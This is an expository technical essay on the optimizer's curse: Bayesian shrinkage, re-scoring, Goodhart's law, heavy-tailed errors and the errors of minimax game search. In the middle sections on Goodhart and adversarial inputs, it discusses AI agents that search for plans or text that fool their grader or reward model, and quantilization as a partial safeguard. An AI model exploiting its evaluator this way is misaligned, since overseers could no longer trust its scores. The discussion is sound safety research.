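The analyst therefore needs a roughly correct prior, and the list of scores is often the best source for one. Smith and Winkler proposed a hierarchical model, in which the prior mean has a prior of its own. Each score then moves toward a value between the analyst's initial guess at the mean and the average of all the scores. In *The optimizer’s curse*, Gelman recalls a 2007 decision-tree paper in which he and his coauthors used hierarchical Bayes for the same purpose. Their second remedy was a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model to estimate how much the procedure overstates.

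*Valuing Winners* uses a simpler version, empirical Bayes, which takes the average score as the prior mean and estimates the prior variance by subtracting the error variance from the observed variance of the scores. A puzzle posted under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* is a good test of this method. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with a number of coins. One label, 50, is exact. Each of the others differs from the true number by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Those nine labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Should one take the box marked 60?

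The nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only 5.0 for real differences between boxes. The weight on each label is therefore 5.0/71.5, or 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4. This makes the box marked 50 the better choice by a narrow margin. All nine boxes actually held 45 coins. The correction led to the right choice, but its estimate for the box marked 60 was still more than four coins too high, mostly because the mean of the nine noisy labels was too high.

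Small lists make this worse. With two options, the method in *Valuing Winners* estimates a prior variance of zero whenever the gap between them is small relative to their errors, and gives both the same value. The method can also underrate an option that really is far better than the rest.

In a hierarchical model, the other options' scores affect the winner's corrected value, and not always downward. Senn's example has a winner with a score of 3, an average score of 1 for the others, a prior centered on zero with variance 1, and an error variance of 0.5. If the true values are independent, the winner's corrected value is 2 however many rivals it had. But suppose the drugs belong to one chemical family, so that part of the prior variance is common to the whole family. With 100 drugs, Senn's formula gives:

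| Share of prior variance that is specific to each drug | Winner's corrected value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 |

If the drugs have identical true effects, the winner's lead is all noise and its corrected value is about the group average. If they differ a good deal, the group's good results count in the winner's favor. Senn found this dependence "a little disturbing", because a single set of results gives little information about how much variance a family shares, so the analyst has to supply the figure. The designer of a diagnostic program would likewise have to decide how closely related to treat two versions of "worn bearing".

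The correction depends on the shape of the prior as well as its width, particularly for the highest scores. Suppose the true values follow an exponential distribution with mean one, and the errors are normal with standard deviation one. For scores well above zero, the right correction is to subtract one, so a score of 6 becomes 5 and a score of 8 becomes 7. A normal prior with the same mean and variance would reduce the same scores to 3.5 and 4.5.

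Some methods try to learn the shape. García Rasines presents Tweedie's formula, which for normal errors gives the posterior mean as

$$E[\mu_i \mid V_i = s] = s + \sigma^2 \frac{d}{ds} \log f(s),$$

where $f$ is the density of all the scores. To the right of the main cluster of scores the density falls, so its slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. The analyst only has to estimate $f$ from the list and never has to state a prior. Unfortunately the winner sits where scores are sparsest, which makes the slope hardest to estimate exactly where the program needs it.

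Other methods use a more flexible prior. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) gives each experiment a prior variance that combines a global scale with a local factor. The local factors follow an inverse-gamma distribution, which gives the prior longer tails than a normal one, so an exceptional result can keep most of its estimate while ordinary results shrink heavily. In genetics, a variant must pass a strict significance threshold before anyone reports it, and Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011) note that the first estimates of its effect are often "grossly inflated" compared with later replications. Their "spike and slab" prior puts a lump of probability on the possibility that the significant result was due to chance and spreads the rest over real effects. Each prior assumes something about how exceptional options arise, and a list of scores rarely contains enough of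 them to test that assumption.

### Scoring the winner again

The second remedy needs no prior. Suppose every option has two unbiased scores, $V^A_i$ and $V^B_i$, whose errors are independent given the true values. The program picks the winner $i^*$ by the first score and reports the second. The first set of scores determines $i^*$ and tells us nothing about the errors in the second, so

$$E[V^B_{i^*} \mid \mu, V^A] = \mu_{i^*} .$$

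The fresh score is right on average, even when the first is inflated. In the 100-option example, the winner's first score averages 3.55, while its fresh score averages 1.77, which matches its average true value. Double Q-learning, a method for training agents by reward, similarly uses one set of estimates to choose an action and another to evaluate it.

The guarantee covers only one use of the fresh scores. If a manager rejects the winner because its fresh score is disappointing, moves on to the runner-up, and continues until some option scores well both times, the second set of scores has become part of the selection. Machine learning researchers do this when they use test set results to choose between models.

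Splitting one set of data to get two estimates also makes the choice worse, and *Valuing Winners* gives a formula for this loss. Suppose two options have 50 observations each, and the true gap between them is a fifth of the standard deviation of individual outcomes. Choosing on all the data picks the wrong option 16 percent of the time. Choosing on half the data and keeping the other half for the forecast raises that to 24 percent. Cross-fitting reduces the loss by choosing on each half in turn, scoring the choice on the other half, and averaging the two results. But if the halves favor different options, the average doesn't estimate the value of either one.

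No single correction did best in the simulations in *Valuing Winners*. For two options, the recommended methods were:

| Gap, in standard deviations of individual outcomes | To forecast the chosen option without bias | To estimate the best option's value without bias | To choose the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Any |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Uncorrected scores |
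| 0.8 | Uncorrected scores | Uncorrected scores | Uncorrected scores |

The last column follows from how shrinkage works. Both options had the same number of observations and the same noise, so no correction could improve on the raw ranking, and splitting the data could only make it worse. At a gap of 0.8, the winner's bias is already small, and correcting it adds more noise than it removes. In another simulation, based on data from a commercial platform for online experiments, cross-fitting had the lowest bias for the chosen option, but empirical Bayes had the lowest mean squared error. A firm that must forecast revenue from one launch might sensibly accept a slightly biased estimate with less variance.

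### When the second estimate isn't independent

Re-scoring reduces the overestimate only if the second score has errors of its own. If the options are equally good and the two scores for each option have normal errors of equal size with correlation $r$, the second score keeps a fraction $r$ of the original overestimate on average. At a correlation of 0.9, the top scorer among 100 such options is still overestimated by 2.26 standard deviations on the second scoring, compared with 2.51 on the first. Re-scoring with the same deterministic network removes none of the overestimate, because it returns the same score.

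Separate data don't guarantee independent errors either. Of the 53 model-based papers in the survey by Bastani and colleagues, 35 used exactly the same model to select and evaluate decisions, and only four trained the evaluating model on separate data. Bastani and colleagues show that even those four had no protection against a fault shared by the selecting and evaluating models.

The first example involves a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line up to a dose of, say, 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. The line is almost perfect over nearly the whole range, with a typical error of about 6 percent of the maximum benefit. But its highest point is at a dose of 1, where it predicts 99.5 percent of the maximum benefit and the patient gets none. A second analyst with new data fits the same line and confirms the prediction.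 More data can't help, because no straight line fits the drop.

Replacing the straight line with a more flexible model does not necessarily remove the bias either, at least when data are limited. In the second example, refugees can go to city A or city B, nearly all past refugees went to B, and a person's job prospects depend on a personal trait but not on the city. The model family includes this correct description, but with so few cases from A, the data can hardly distinguish an effect of the trait everywhere from an effect in B only. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large coefficients, assigns half the effect to each. The fitted model therefore understates how badly people with a low value of the trait would do in A, and an optimizer sends them there. Averaged over everyone, the predicted outcomes are too high by about 0.2 times the size of the trait's effect. A second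 model trained on separate data splits the effect the same way and so predicts the same illusory gain. The bias persists as the dataset grows if cases from A become correspondingly rare.

The refugee simulation, in which no assignment could do better than chance, also tested evaluating assignments with models trained on resampled versions of the data. Resampling didn't reduce the bias of a penalized logistic regression, and it left much of the bias of gradient-boosted trees. It removed most of the bias of random forests, but their errors were still sizable in other versions of the simulation. Part of the remaining error comes from overlap between the resampled datasets, and part from each type of model making similar errors across datasets.

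Going back to real outcomes did work. If past assignments were random with known probabilities, an evaluator can take the refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them and weight their results by how unlikely that placement was. This estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong, but with 43 cities and 1,000 test cases it was too noisy to be very useful. A hybrid method uses the weighted outcomes to correct a model's predictions. It is also unbiased, and it is less noisy when the model is good. The simulation therefore doesn't show that refugee matching fails. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the team whose matching system they had imitated produced new estimates of the system's gains that didn't rely on a model.

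For the pump program, the equivalent is a record of repairs, which lets the maintenance department compare the average score of the winning diagnoses with the share that mechanics confirmed. About twenty repairs would be enough to show that diagnoses scored at 0.7 are right only 46 percent of the time. Detecting a gap between 0.50 and 0.46 would take more than six hundred repairs.

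## When searching more options picks a worse one

The optimizer's curse alone doesn't make a wider search pick a worse option. In the earlier example with equally noisy scores, going from 10 options to 1,000 inflated the winner's score, but the winner's true value also rose, from 1.09 to 2.29.

Adding an option to a list either leaves the winner in place or replaces it with one that scores higher. Extra options can therefore make the winner worse on average only if, somewhere on the scale, average true value falls as the score rises.

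### Why more options usually help

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this argument exact for options drawn independently from one population:

$$E[\mu_{i^*}] = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du .$$

Here $u$ is the share of the population that scores below a given option, $Q(u)$ is the average true value of options at that point in the ranking, and $n u^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the winner's position. With 64 options, half of all winners come from roughly the top 1 percent of the population, so we can infer little about an evaluator's accuracy on winners from its accuracy on typical options.

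If $Q$ never falls, the winner's true value never falls as $n$ grows. Gui and colleagues prove that $Q$ never falls when the errors are independent of the true values and have a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upward. The normal distribution is log-concave. For normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average true value at score $s$ rises at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(\mu_i \mid V_i = s)/\sigma^2$, which can't be negative. The returns still diminish, as in the earlier example, where each tenfold increase in options added less than the one before.

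### Two kinds of option

Now suppose the evaluator is much noisier on some options than on others. A network that diagnoses pumps might have learned from thousands of blocked filters and worn bearings, but from hardly any pumps with three rare faults at once. Call the familiar explanations ordinary and the unfamiliar ones odd:

| Kind | Share of options | Mean true value | Standard deviation of true values | Standard deviation of errors |
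|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Odd | 1% | −2 | 1 | 3 |

The evaluator is unbiased for every option of both kinds. Over the whole population its reliability is 0.75, and its scores have a correlation of 0.87 with the true values, so it would do well on an ordinary test. Integrating the formula numerically gives:

| Number of options | Winner's score | Chance that the winner is odd | Winner's true value |
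|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 32% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 89% | −0.7 |
| 100,000 | 8.2 | almost 100% | −1.0 |

The true value of the top-scoring option peaks at just under 2.1, with about 200 options, and then falls below that of an option picked at random. The top score keeps rising as the search covers more options.

A list of 100 has about one odd option. The best ordinary score is about 2.8. Odd scores average −2 with a standard deviation of 3.16, so they beat the best ordinary score only about 6 percent of the time. In a list of 10,000, the best of the 9,900 ordinary scores is about 4.3, while the best of the 100 odd ones is about $-2 + 3.16 \times 2.51 = 5.9$. The wider spread of the odd scores now matters more than their lower average. An odd winner from the longer list is worth −1.2 on average, and occasional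 ordinary winners raise the average across all winners to −0.7.

The unequal errors cause this decline, and the lower true values of the odd options make it worse. If odd options were as good as ordinary ones but still had errors six times as large, the winner's true value would fall from about 2 with 100 options to 0.8 with 10,000. If odd options had lower true values but ordinary errors, they would almost never win. True values in this example have no upper limit, so a wide enough search would eventually find good odd options too, but it would need about 300 billion options for the winner to be as good as one picked at random.

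In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) prove a similar result for correct and incorrect answers. If both have normally distributed scores and the incorrect answers' scores are more spread out, the chance of choosing a correct answer falls to zero as the search widens, no matter how much higher correct answers score on average. With only two answers, whether picking the higher-scoring one beats picking at random depends only on how often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. An evaluator can therefore pass a test that compares answers in pairs and still fail in a wide search. The paper also gives a formula for the width at which incorrect answers catch up, but it ignores how common correct and incorrect answers are, so the width it gives is much too small when incorrect answers are rare.

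Testing the search at small widths wouldn't reveal the problem either. An engineer who tried the two-kinds evaluator on lists of up to 200 options would see steady improvement. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores hardly affects the winner until the search compares about $1/\delta$ options. They also show that no finite set of test options can show that a wider search is safe.

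### Telling the kinds apart

If the program knows which options are odd, it can solve the problem by shrinking the two kinds of score differently. It multiplies ordinary scores by 0.8 and moves odd scores nine tenths of the way to −2. The best odd score then falls from 5.9 to −1.2, and the best ordinary score from 4.3 to 3.4. An odd option would need an original score above 50 to be chosen. The chosen option is now worth 2.2 on average with 100 options and 3.4 with 10,000, so searching more options helps again.

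Shrinking every score by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged, and the odd options would still win. A program that knows how common each kind is, but can't tell which option belongs to which, can do somewhat better. It can work out the average true value at each score over both kinds:

| Score | Chance that the option is odd | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4% | 2.3 |
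| 3.5 | 10% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 26% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 87% | −0.6 |
| 6 | over 99% | −1.2 |

The program does best to choose an option that scores about 3.5, even if others on the list score 6. This rule prevents the decline, but the chosen option is never worth more than about 2.4 on average, however many options the program compares.

*AISC team report* (2023), from a team at the AI Safety Camp research program, found the same shape with a continuous range of errors. Each option's error was normal, with a standard deviation that the searcher couldn't observe, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. The average true value rose with the score at first, then fell back toward the population average, because a very high score was most likely the result of unusually noisy scoring.

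### Errors with heavy tails

Mixing bell curves of different widths in this way produces a heavy-tailed distribution, whose tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Heavy-tailed errors can make a wider search pick a worse option, even if every option's error comes from the same distribution and is independent of the option's true value.

Suppose half of all options have a true value of 1 and the other half 0. The table gives the chance that an option with a certain score is one of the good ones, for three kinds of error:

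| Score | Normal, standard deviation 1 | Laplace, scale 1 | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

A bad option needs an error of 10 to score 10, and a good one needs an error of 9. Under a bell curve, an error of 10 is thousands of times less likely than one of 9, so the option is almost certainly good. The Laplace distribution falls off exponentially on each side, so each extra unit of error is about 2.7 times less likely, and all scores above 1 give the same evidence. Student's t has a heavy tail, so an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, and a score of 100 gives almost no evidence about whether the option is good.

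Gui and colleagues prove that these three patterns hold when the true values have an upper limit and the errors are independent of them. As the search widens, the winner's true value approaches the maximum with normal errors, levels off between the average and the maximum with Laplace errors, and returns to the average with heavy-tailed errors. If a search with heavy-tailed errors beats random choice at some width, it must therefore have a best width, beyond which more options make the choice worse. The best width can be very large. In simulations with up to 512 options, the winner's true value always declined eventually when the errors were t-distributed with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, but with 30 degrees of freedom it was still improving at 512.

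Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two related theorems for true values that may have no upper limit. They model selection as choosing at random among the options that score at least $t$, and let $t$ grow. Write $\mu$ for an option's true value and $\varepsilon$ for its error. In the heavy-tailed theorem, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent, $\mu$ has a finite mean, and the errors are subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails:

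$$\lim_{x\to\infty} \frac{P(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 > x)}{P(\varepsilon > x)} = 2 .$$

In other words, when two independent errors have a huge sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The true values must also have a sufficiently lighter tail than the errors:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{t^p\, P(\mu > t)}{P(\varepsilon > t)} = 0 \quad \text{for some } p > 1 .$$

Under these conditions, $E[\mu \mid \mu + \varepsilon \ge t]$ approaches $E[\mu]$, so extremely strong selection does no better than none.

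The light-tailed theorem also requires $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ to be independent. If they are, $P(\varepsilon > t+1)/P(\varepsilon > t)$ approaches zero, and $\mu$ has a finite mean and no upper limit, then $E[\mu \mid \mu + \varepsilon \ge t]$ grows without limit as $t$ increases. Normal errors satisfy the tail condition, but Laplace errors don't, because their ratio stays at about 0.37.

The name refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa concluded from an earlier version of these results that with light-tailed errors "you can go full speed ahead". A commenter objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up where you started isn't very bad. The reply was that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill completely but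 doesn't become worse than an untrained one, and that under independence, selection can't do worse than the average. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful.

### When the errors depend on the true values

The two-kinds search does worse than random choice because the options with large errors also tend to be bad. Gui and colleagues prove a limiting version of this result. They assume that the true values lie in a bounded range and that the errors are normal, with a standard deviation that depends continuously on the true value and is largest at a single point. As the search widens, the winner's true value approaches that point, so if the worst options have the largest errors, the search ends up choosing them. In one simulation,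 the winner's true value fell by 1.94 from its peak, to below the average, on a scale that ran from −1.73 to 1.73.

Search can fail this way even when the evaluator scores every bad option correctly. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a standard normal distribution. Options with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other options, including the best ones, have no error. The errors are unbiased and light-tailed, but options with errors reach high scores far more often than excellent options do, so they dominate the top of the list. As the search considers more options, the selected true value approaches 1, whereas it would grow without limit if every option had the same error distribution. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but normal errors favor the upper end of the range from −1 to 1.) Making an evaluator more accurate on the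 best options can therefore make a very strong search worse.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes Goodhart's law without assuming that errors are independent of the true values. The assumption matters a lot in practice, because Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, yet other researchers had found that optimizing strongly against such models lowered the true quality of the results. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true values.

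### Inputs that fool the evaluator

So far, every option has come from a fixed population, and a search over $n$ options reaches roughly the top $1/n$ of that population's scores. A search that builds its own candidates, keeping each change that raises the score, can reach much rarer options. When Kwa and colleagues optimized strings of text directly against a reward model, they got strings that a language model would produce about once in $10^{582}$ attempts. An adversarial input is one that someone has constructed to fool a model. A distribution of errors estimated from typical options may be useless for predicting errors on such inputs, because no typical option resembles them.

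A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* doubted that independent noise is a good model of what goes wrong. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but that connection would break completely in a world full of inanimate copies of smiling faces. An expert reader can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one full of superhumanly clever manipulation.

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues that some AI designs make this failure almost inevitable. In these designs, an actor proposes plans only to get high scores from a grader. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Any grader that people can build will give some useless plans enormous scores, and an actor that searches all plans for the highest score will find them. Even with a goal as simple as producing diamonds,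 the actor looks for plans that the grader estimates will produce many, whether or not they would.

TurnTrout illustrates this with a child whose mother wants him to work hard at school. One version of the child cares about working hard, while the other cares only about making plans his mother would rate as hard work. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans more highly when they involve him, so the second child starts spending time near the gym teacher. A much more intelligent version of this child might discover a meaningless pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that his mother would rate at ten million.

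The argument applies even to a grader that exists only as a calculation inside the program, so the actor doesn't have to tamper with a physical one. One commenter thought the essay blurred that distinction, and TurnTrout replied that none of its arguments relied on tampering. The argument assumes that the search reaches the plans that fool the grader, and most of the replies concern that assumption.

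### Can a searcher allow for its own errors?

One reply to TurnTrout was that a sensible agent would evaluate its search method as well as its plans. It would predict that generating every plan and taking the highest-scoring one would lead it to choose a plan that fooled its grader, so it would search some other way. TurnTrout largely agreed. He said he was mainly arguing against maximizing over *all* plans, and that a reflective agent would avoid parts of the search space likely to contain plans that fool it.

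Others doubted that limiting the search would be enough. They argued that people consider few plans and still fall for scams and cults, and that an AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might run into dangerous ideas just as often. TurnTrout accepted that some risk remains, but he wanted to know how large it is. He thought there was an important difference between an agent that sometimes stumbles on dangerous ideas and one that looks for them.

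Commenters also suggested making the grader harder to fool, for instance by letting it refuse to score plans it can't judge safely, or using several graders and favoring plans they agree on. They pointed out that charitable funders already face applicants who write proposals to impress them, and respond by improving their evaluations. TurnTrout answered that funders can't avoid people with other aims, but a designer shouldn't build a system whose parts work against each other. This is a reasonable objection to the design, but it doesn't show that the defenses would fail. How well they work depends on how strong the search is compared with the grader.

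Stuart Armstrong argued more generally for maximizing while properly accounting for uncertainty. In his example from *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, people care about 100 of roughly a thousand variables, and the agent doesn't know which. Once about 40 variables have become hard to raise, at least one of them almost certainly matters, so the agent has to attend to all the variables instead of pushing a few to extremes. He later conceded, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, that the problem remains whenever the agent's model leaves out some key variables.

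Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), argues that this is the normal situation. The proof that Bayesian correction removes disappointment assumes a correct prior, or at least that one of the hypotheses considered is true. Experience can correct an evaluator that is regularly too optimistic, but gives little protection at extreme scores the agent has rarely or never seen. Demski suspects that an evaluator that represents uncertainty can withstand a stronger search but will still fail if the search is strong enough.

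In the two-kinds example, searching more options can make the program pick a worse one if it can tell the kinds apart but underestimates the errors in odd options' scores. Suppose it uses a standard deviation of 1 for those errors, when the correct figure is 3. It then moves odd options' scores only halfway to −2. With 10,000 options, it still picks an ordinary option about 97 percent of the time. With 10 million, it picks an odd option more than half the time, and the odd options it picks are worth about −0.6 on average.

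Demski is more hopeful about quantilization, which means choosing at random from the top few percent of a trusted set of options instead of taking the best one. In the two-kinds example, a random choice from the top 1 percent of scores is worth about 2.1 on average. Widening the search doesn't change this, because the top 1 percent always has the same mixture of kinds. But a choice from the top 0.1 percent is worth only 1.4, and a program that can't recognize odd options can't find the right cutoff from the scores alone. A commenter on TurnTrout's essay similarly complained that quantilization lets a designer trade capability for safety but doesn't make the system safe.

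## How minimax search can amplify scoring errors

A wider search adds options to a single comparison, while a deeper search makes comparisons at more levels. The winner at one level becomes a candidate at the next, and its score still includes any error that helped it win. Researchers first worked out what happens to these errors in minimax search, the standard method for games such as chess and checkers.

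### Backing up scores when two players alternate

Suppose a program must choose between moves A and B. It could score the two resulting positions and take the higher. To search one level deeper, it lists the opponent's replies and scores the positions they lead to, always from its own side:

| Move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Backed-up score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 2 |
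| B | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so each move gets the lower of its two scores. The program then plays B, which has the higher backed-up score, even though the highest-scoring position follows A. For a deeper search, the program expands the tree further, scores the positions at the frontier, and alternates between taking the lowest and highest scores back up to the current position.

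Minimax's backed-up scores are exact if the frontier scores are exact. The original theory started from finished games, where the result was known. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) says Norbert Wiener suggested in 1948 that a program could look only a few moves ahead and apply the same rule to rough guesses instead of results. The program then backs up the guesses as if they were correct.

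Some scoring errors don't change the program's move. If the evaluator had given 9 instead of 7 to the best position behind A, the program would still have played B. But if it had given 1 instead of 4 to the worst position behind B, the program would have switched to A. Whether deeper search helps or harms depends on how many errors the comparisons discard and how many they pass up the tree.

### Following the errors up a tree

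The simplest model has two moves in every position and no draws, so under perfect play every position is either won or lost for the player about to move. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. Otherwise it is lost.

Suppose a share $w$ of the positions at one level is won, independently of one another. A position one level up is lost with probability $w^2$, so the share of won positions stays the same from level to level only if

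$$w = 1 - w^2, \qquad w = \frac{\sqrt5 - 1}{2} \approx 0.618 .$$

In a tall tree, any other share at the bottom makes the outcome at the top almost certain in advance, so the balanced case is the interesting one.

Suppose an evaluator labels each frontier position "won" or "lost" and occasionally makes mistakes. It labels a lost position won with probability $a$ and a won position lost with probability $b$.

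A lost position has two successors, both won for the opponent. The search labels it correctly only if both successors have the right label. If either has the wrong one, the player seems to have a winning move:

$$a' = 1 - (1-b)^2 = 2b - b^2 .$$

For won positions, the number of winning moves matters. A share $2w(1-w)/w$ of them, or 76.4 percent, have exactly one winning move, and the other 23.6 percent have two. If there is one, the search misses the win when that successor has the wrong label and the other has the right one. If there are two, both labels must be wrong:

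$$b' = 0.764\,a(1-b) + 0.236\,a^2 .$$

Judea Pearl analyzed recursions of this kind in 1984, and Lim and Lee (2006), in *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, reprint his equations for any number of moves. The overall error rate is $0.382a + 0.618b$. Starting from 10 percent errors of both kinds:

| Levels backed up | Lost positions labeled won | Won positions labeled lost | All errors | Chance of choosing the right move |
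|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 82.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 27.5% | 25.4% | 75.2% |
| 12 | 21.8% | 61.9% | 46.5% | 58.2% |

The last column is for a player who has one winning move and one losing move and picks at random if both get the same label. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* gives the chance of a wrong choice as $(a+b)/2$.

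Scoring errors begin to grow in lost positions, where every move loses. The search keeps only the highest-scoring move, so if one losing move is mistakenly scored as a win, the whole position is scored as a win, even when the other move is scored correctly. One level up, this false win for one player hides a real win for the other, and 76.4 percent of won positions have no second winning move that could correct the score. As in the optimizer's curse, the search selects an inflated score, but here that score also goes into the next comparison.

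When errors are small, we can drop the products of error rates, which leaves $a' \approx 2b$ and $b' \approx 0.764a$. Each rate is then multiplied by $2 \times 0.764 = 1.528$ over two levels, or by about $\sqrt{1.528} \approx 1.24$ per level. The first step in the table, from 10.0 to 11.7 percent, is a little slower because two errors sometimes cancel out when errors are this common.

After many levels, the labels stop carrying information. With 10 percent errors, the evaluator labels 59.4 percent of frontier positions won, slightly below the true 61.8 percent. If $q$ is the share labeled won at one level, the share at the next is $1 - q^2$. A small departure from 61.8 percent therefore alternates between above and below at each level and grows by the same factor of 1.24. The search labels only 1 percent of positions won after 18 levels and 99.99 percent after 19, so nearly every choice is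 a tie. An evaluator that labeled exactly 61.8 percent of positions won would avoid this drift, but its backed-up labels would gradually become unrelated to the true outcomes, so its choices would be just as random.

### More moves, faster growth

Lim and Lee explain the growth by weighing how often minimax filters out a single error against how many positions could contain one. With $B$ moves per position, an error in one randomly chosen position changes the value two levels up with probability at most $1/B$. But each position has $B^2$ descendants two levels down, and any of them could contain an error, so the rate of either kind of error can grow by a factor of up to $B$ every two levels. For balanced trees with two moves per position, they find a maximum growth factor of about 1.54, below the limit of 2.

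Lim and Lee studied another source of error. Programs that skip some moves to save time can miss the best one. If a program skips moves at the same rate throughout the tree, the number of mistakes again grows faster than the minimax comparisons can filter them out. Lim and Lee recommend reducing the skipping rate exponentially with depth.

Beal's model from 1980, which his thesis reproduces in edited form, gives the growth rate for any number of moves. Let $\ell$ be the share of lost positions, which in a balanced tree satisfies $(1-\ell)^B = \ell$, and let both kinds of error have the same small rate $e$. A lost position has $B$ successors that could each have a wrong label, so its error rate becomes about $Be$. A won position is at risk from a single error only if it has exactly one winning move. Such positions make up a share $B\ell(1-\ell)^{B-1}$ of all positions, which equals $B\ell^2/(1-\ell)$.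 Adding the two contributions gives

$$e' \approx \ell \cdot Be + \frac{B\ell^2}{1-\ell}\, e = \frac{B\ell}{1-\ell}\, e .$$

| Moves per position | Share of lost positions | Growth of errors per level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.382 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 0.245 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 0.106 | 2.37 |
| 40 | 0.066 | 2.82 |

The growth factors come from Beal. In a lost position with forty moves, the search has forty chances to mistake a losing move for a winning one. The approximation holds only while $e$ is much smaller than $1/B$, because an error rate cannot keep doubling for long.

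Beal had hoped to show that backing up scores makes them more trustworthy, and he called the result "disappointing". One possible explanation he listed was that he might be measuring the wrong thing, since a program has to choose a move rather than judge positions accurately. In the two-move model, though, the choices get worse along with the labels.

### Nau's theorem

Dana Nau measured the choice of move directly. In his trees, which he called $G(m,n)$, every position has $m+n$ moves. Where the choice matters, $m$ moves are right and $n$ are wrong. Elsewhere, all moves lead to the same result. The evaluator gives each position a whole number from 0 to some maximum. Its errors are independent and have the same distribution at every position, except that the distribution for losses mirrors the one for wins.

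Let $D(d)$ be the chance that a search of depth $d$ picks a right move where the choice matters. In 1980 Nau proved that for almost every error distribution, and for all but finitely many values of $m$ and $n$,

$$\lim_{d\to\infty} D(d) = \frac{m}{m+n} ,$$

which is the success rate of someone choosing at random. The limit is for infinite trees, but cutting one off at any level produces a finite game. In that game, deeper searches make increasingly random choices until they get close enough to the end to see the actual results.

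"Almost every" means that the exceptional error distributions have measure zero, so a distribution drawn at random has probability zero of being one of them. An evaluator that never makes mistakes is one exception.

The exceptions for $m$ and $n$ are easier to run into. Suppose an evaluator has only two labels and a 10 percent error rate. In $G(1,1)$, every win depends on a single move, so small errors grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or 1.41, per level. In $G(2,1)$, the search misses a win only if it misjudges both right moves, which is rare enough that deeper search helps. The chance of a right choice rises from 96 percent at depth 1 to more than 98 percent at depth 4. But with two right moves among ten, the search again becomes useless, because any of a lost position's ten successors could produce a false win. An extra winning move helps only if the evaluator is accurate enough for the number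 of moves.

Nau traced the loss of quality to ties. As the search gets deeper, all the moves at a position become more likely to receive the same backed-up score, and when they do, the program has to choose among them at random. In 1983 Nau proved a more general theorem about such ties. He assumed that every position, even a lost one, has at least some minimum probability of receiving the evaluator's highest score, regardless of the other scores at that level. If this minimum is above a threshold, the probability that all the moves tie approaches 1 as depth grows. The threshold is the lost share in the table above, so it is 0.382 for two moves and falls toward zero as the number of moves increases. With ten moves and a minimum probability of 0.2, for example, all ten moves tie more than 99.99 percent of the time at depth 6.

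The result need not conflict with the idea that more information can't hurt. Nau (1979) argues in *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees* that the search gathers estimates, which may be wrong, and that in some trees the real information gets lost among the errors. A program that ignored the deeper scores would do no worse than before, but minimax search uses only those scores.

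Nau's dissertation also applies the model to problems without an opponent. Proving a theorem takes only one approach that works, but every lemma in that approach must be true. In the search tree, levels where one branch must succeed alternate with levels where all must succeed, just as the two players' turns alternate in a game tree. If a program estimates which lemmas are true instead of proving them, the search could amplify its errors in the same way.

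### The board-splitting game

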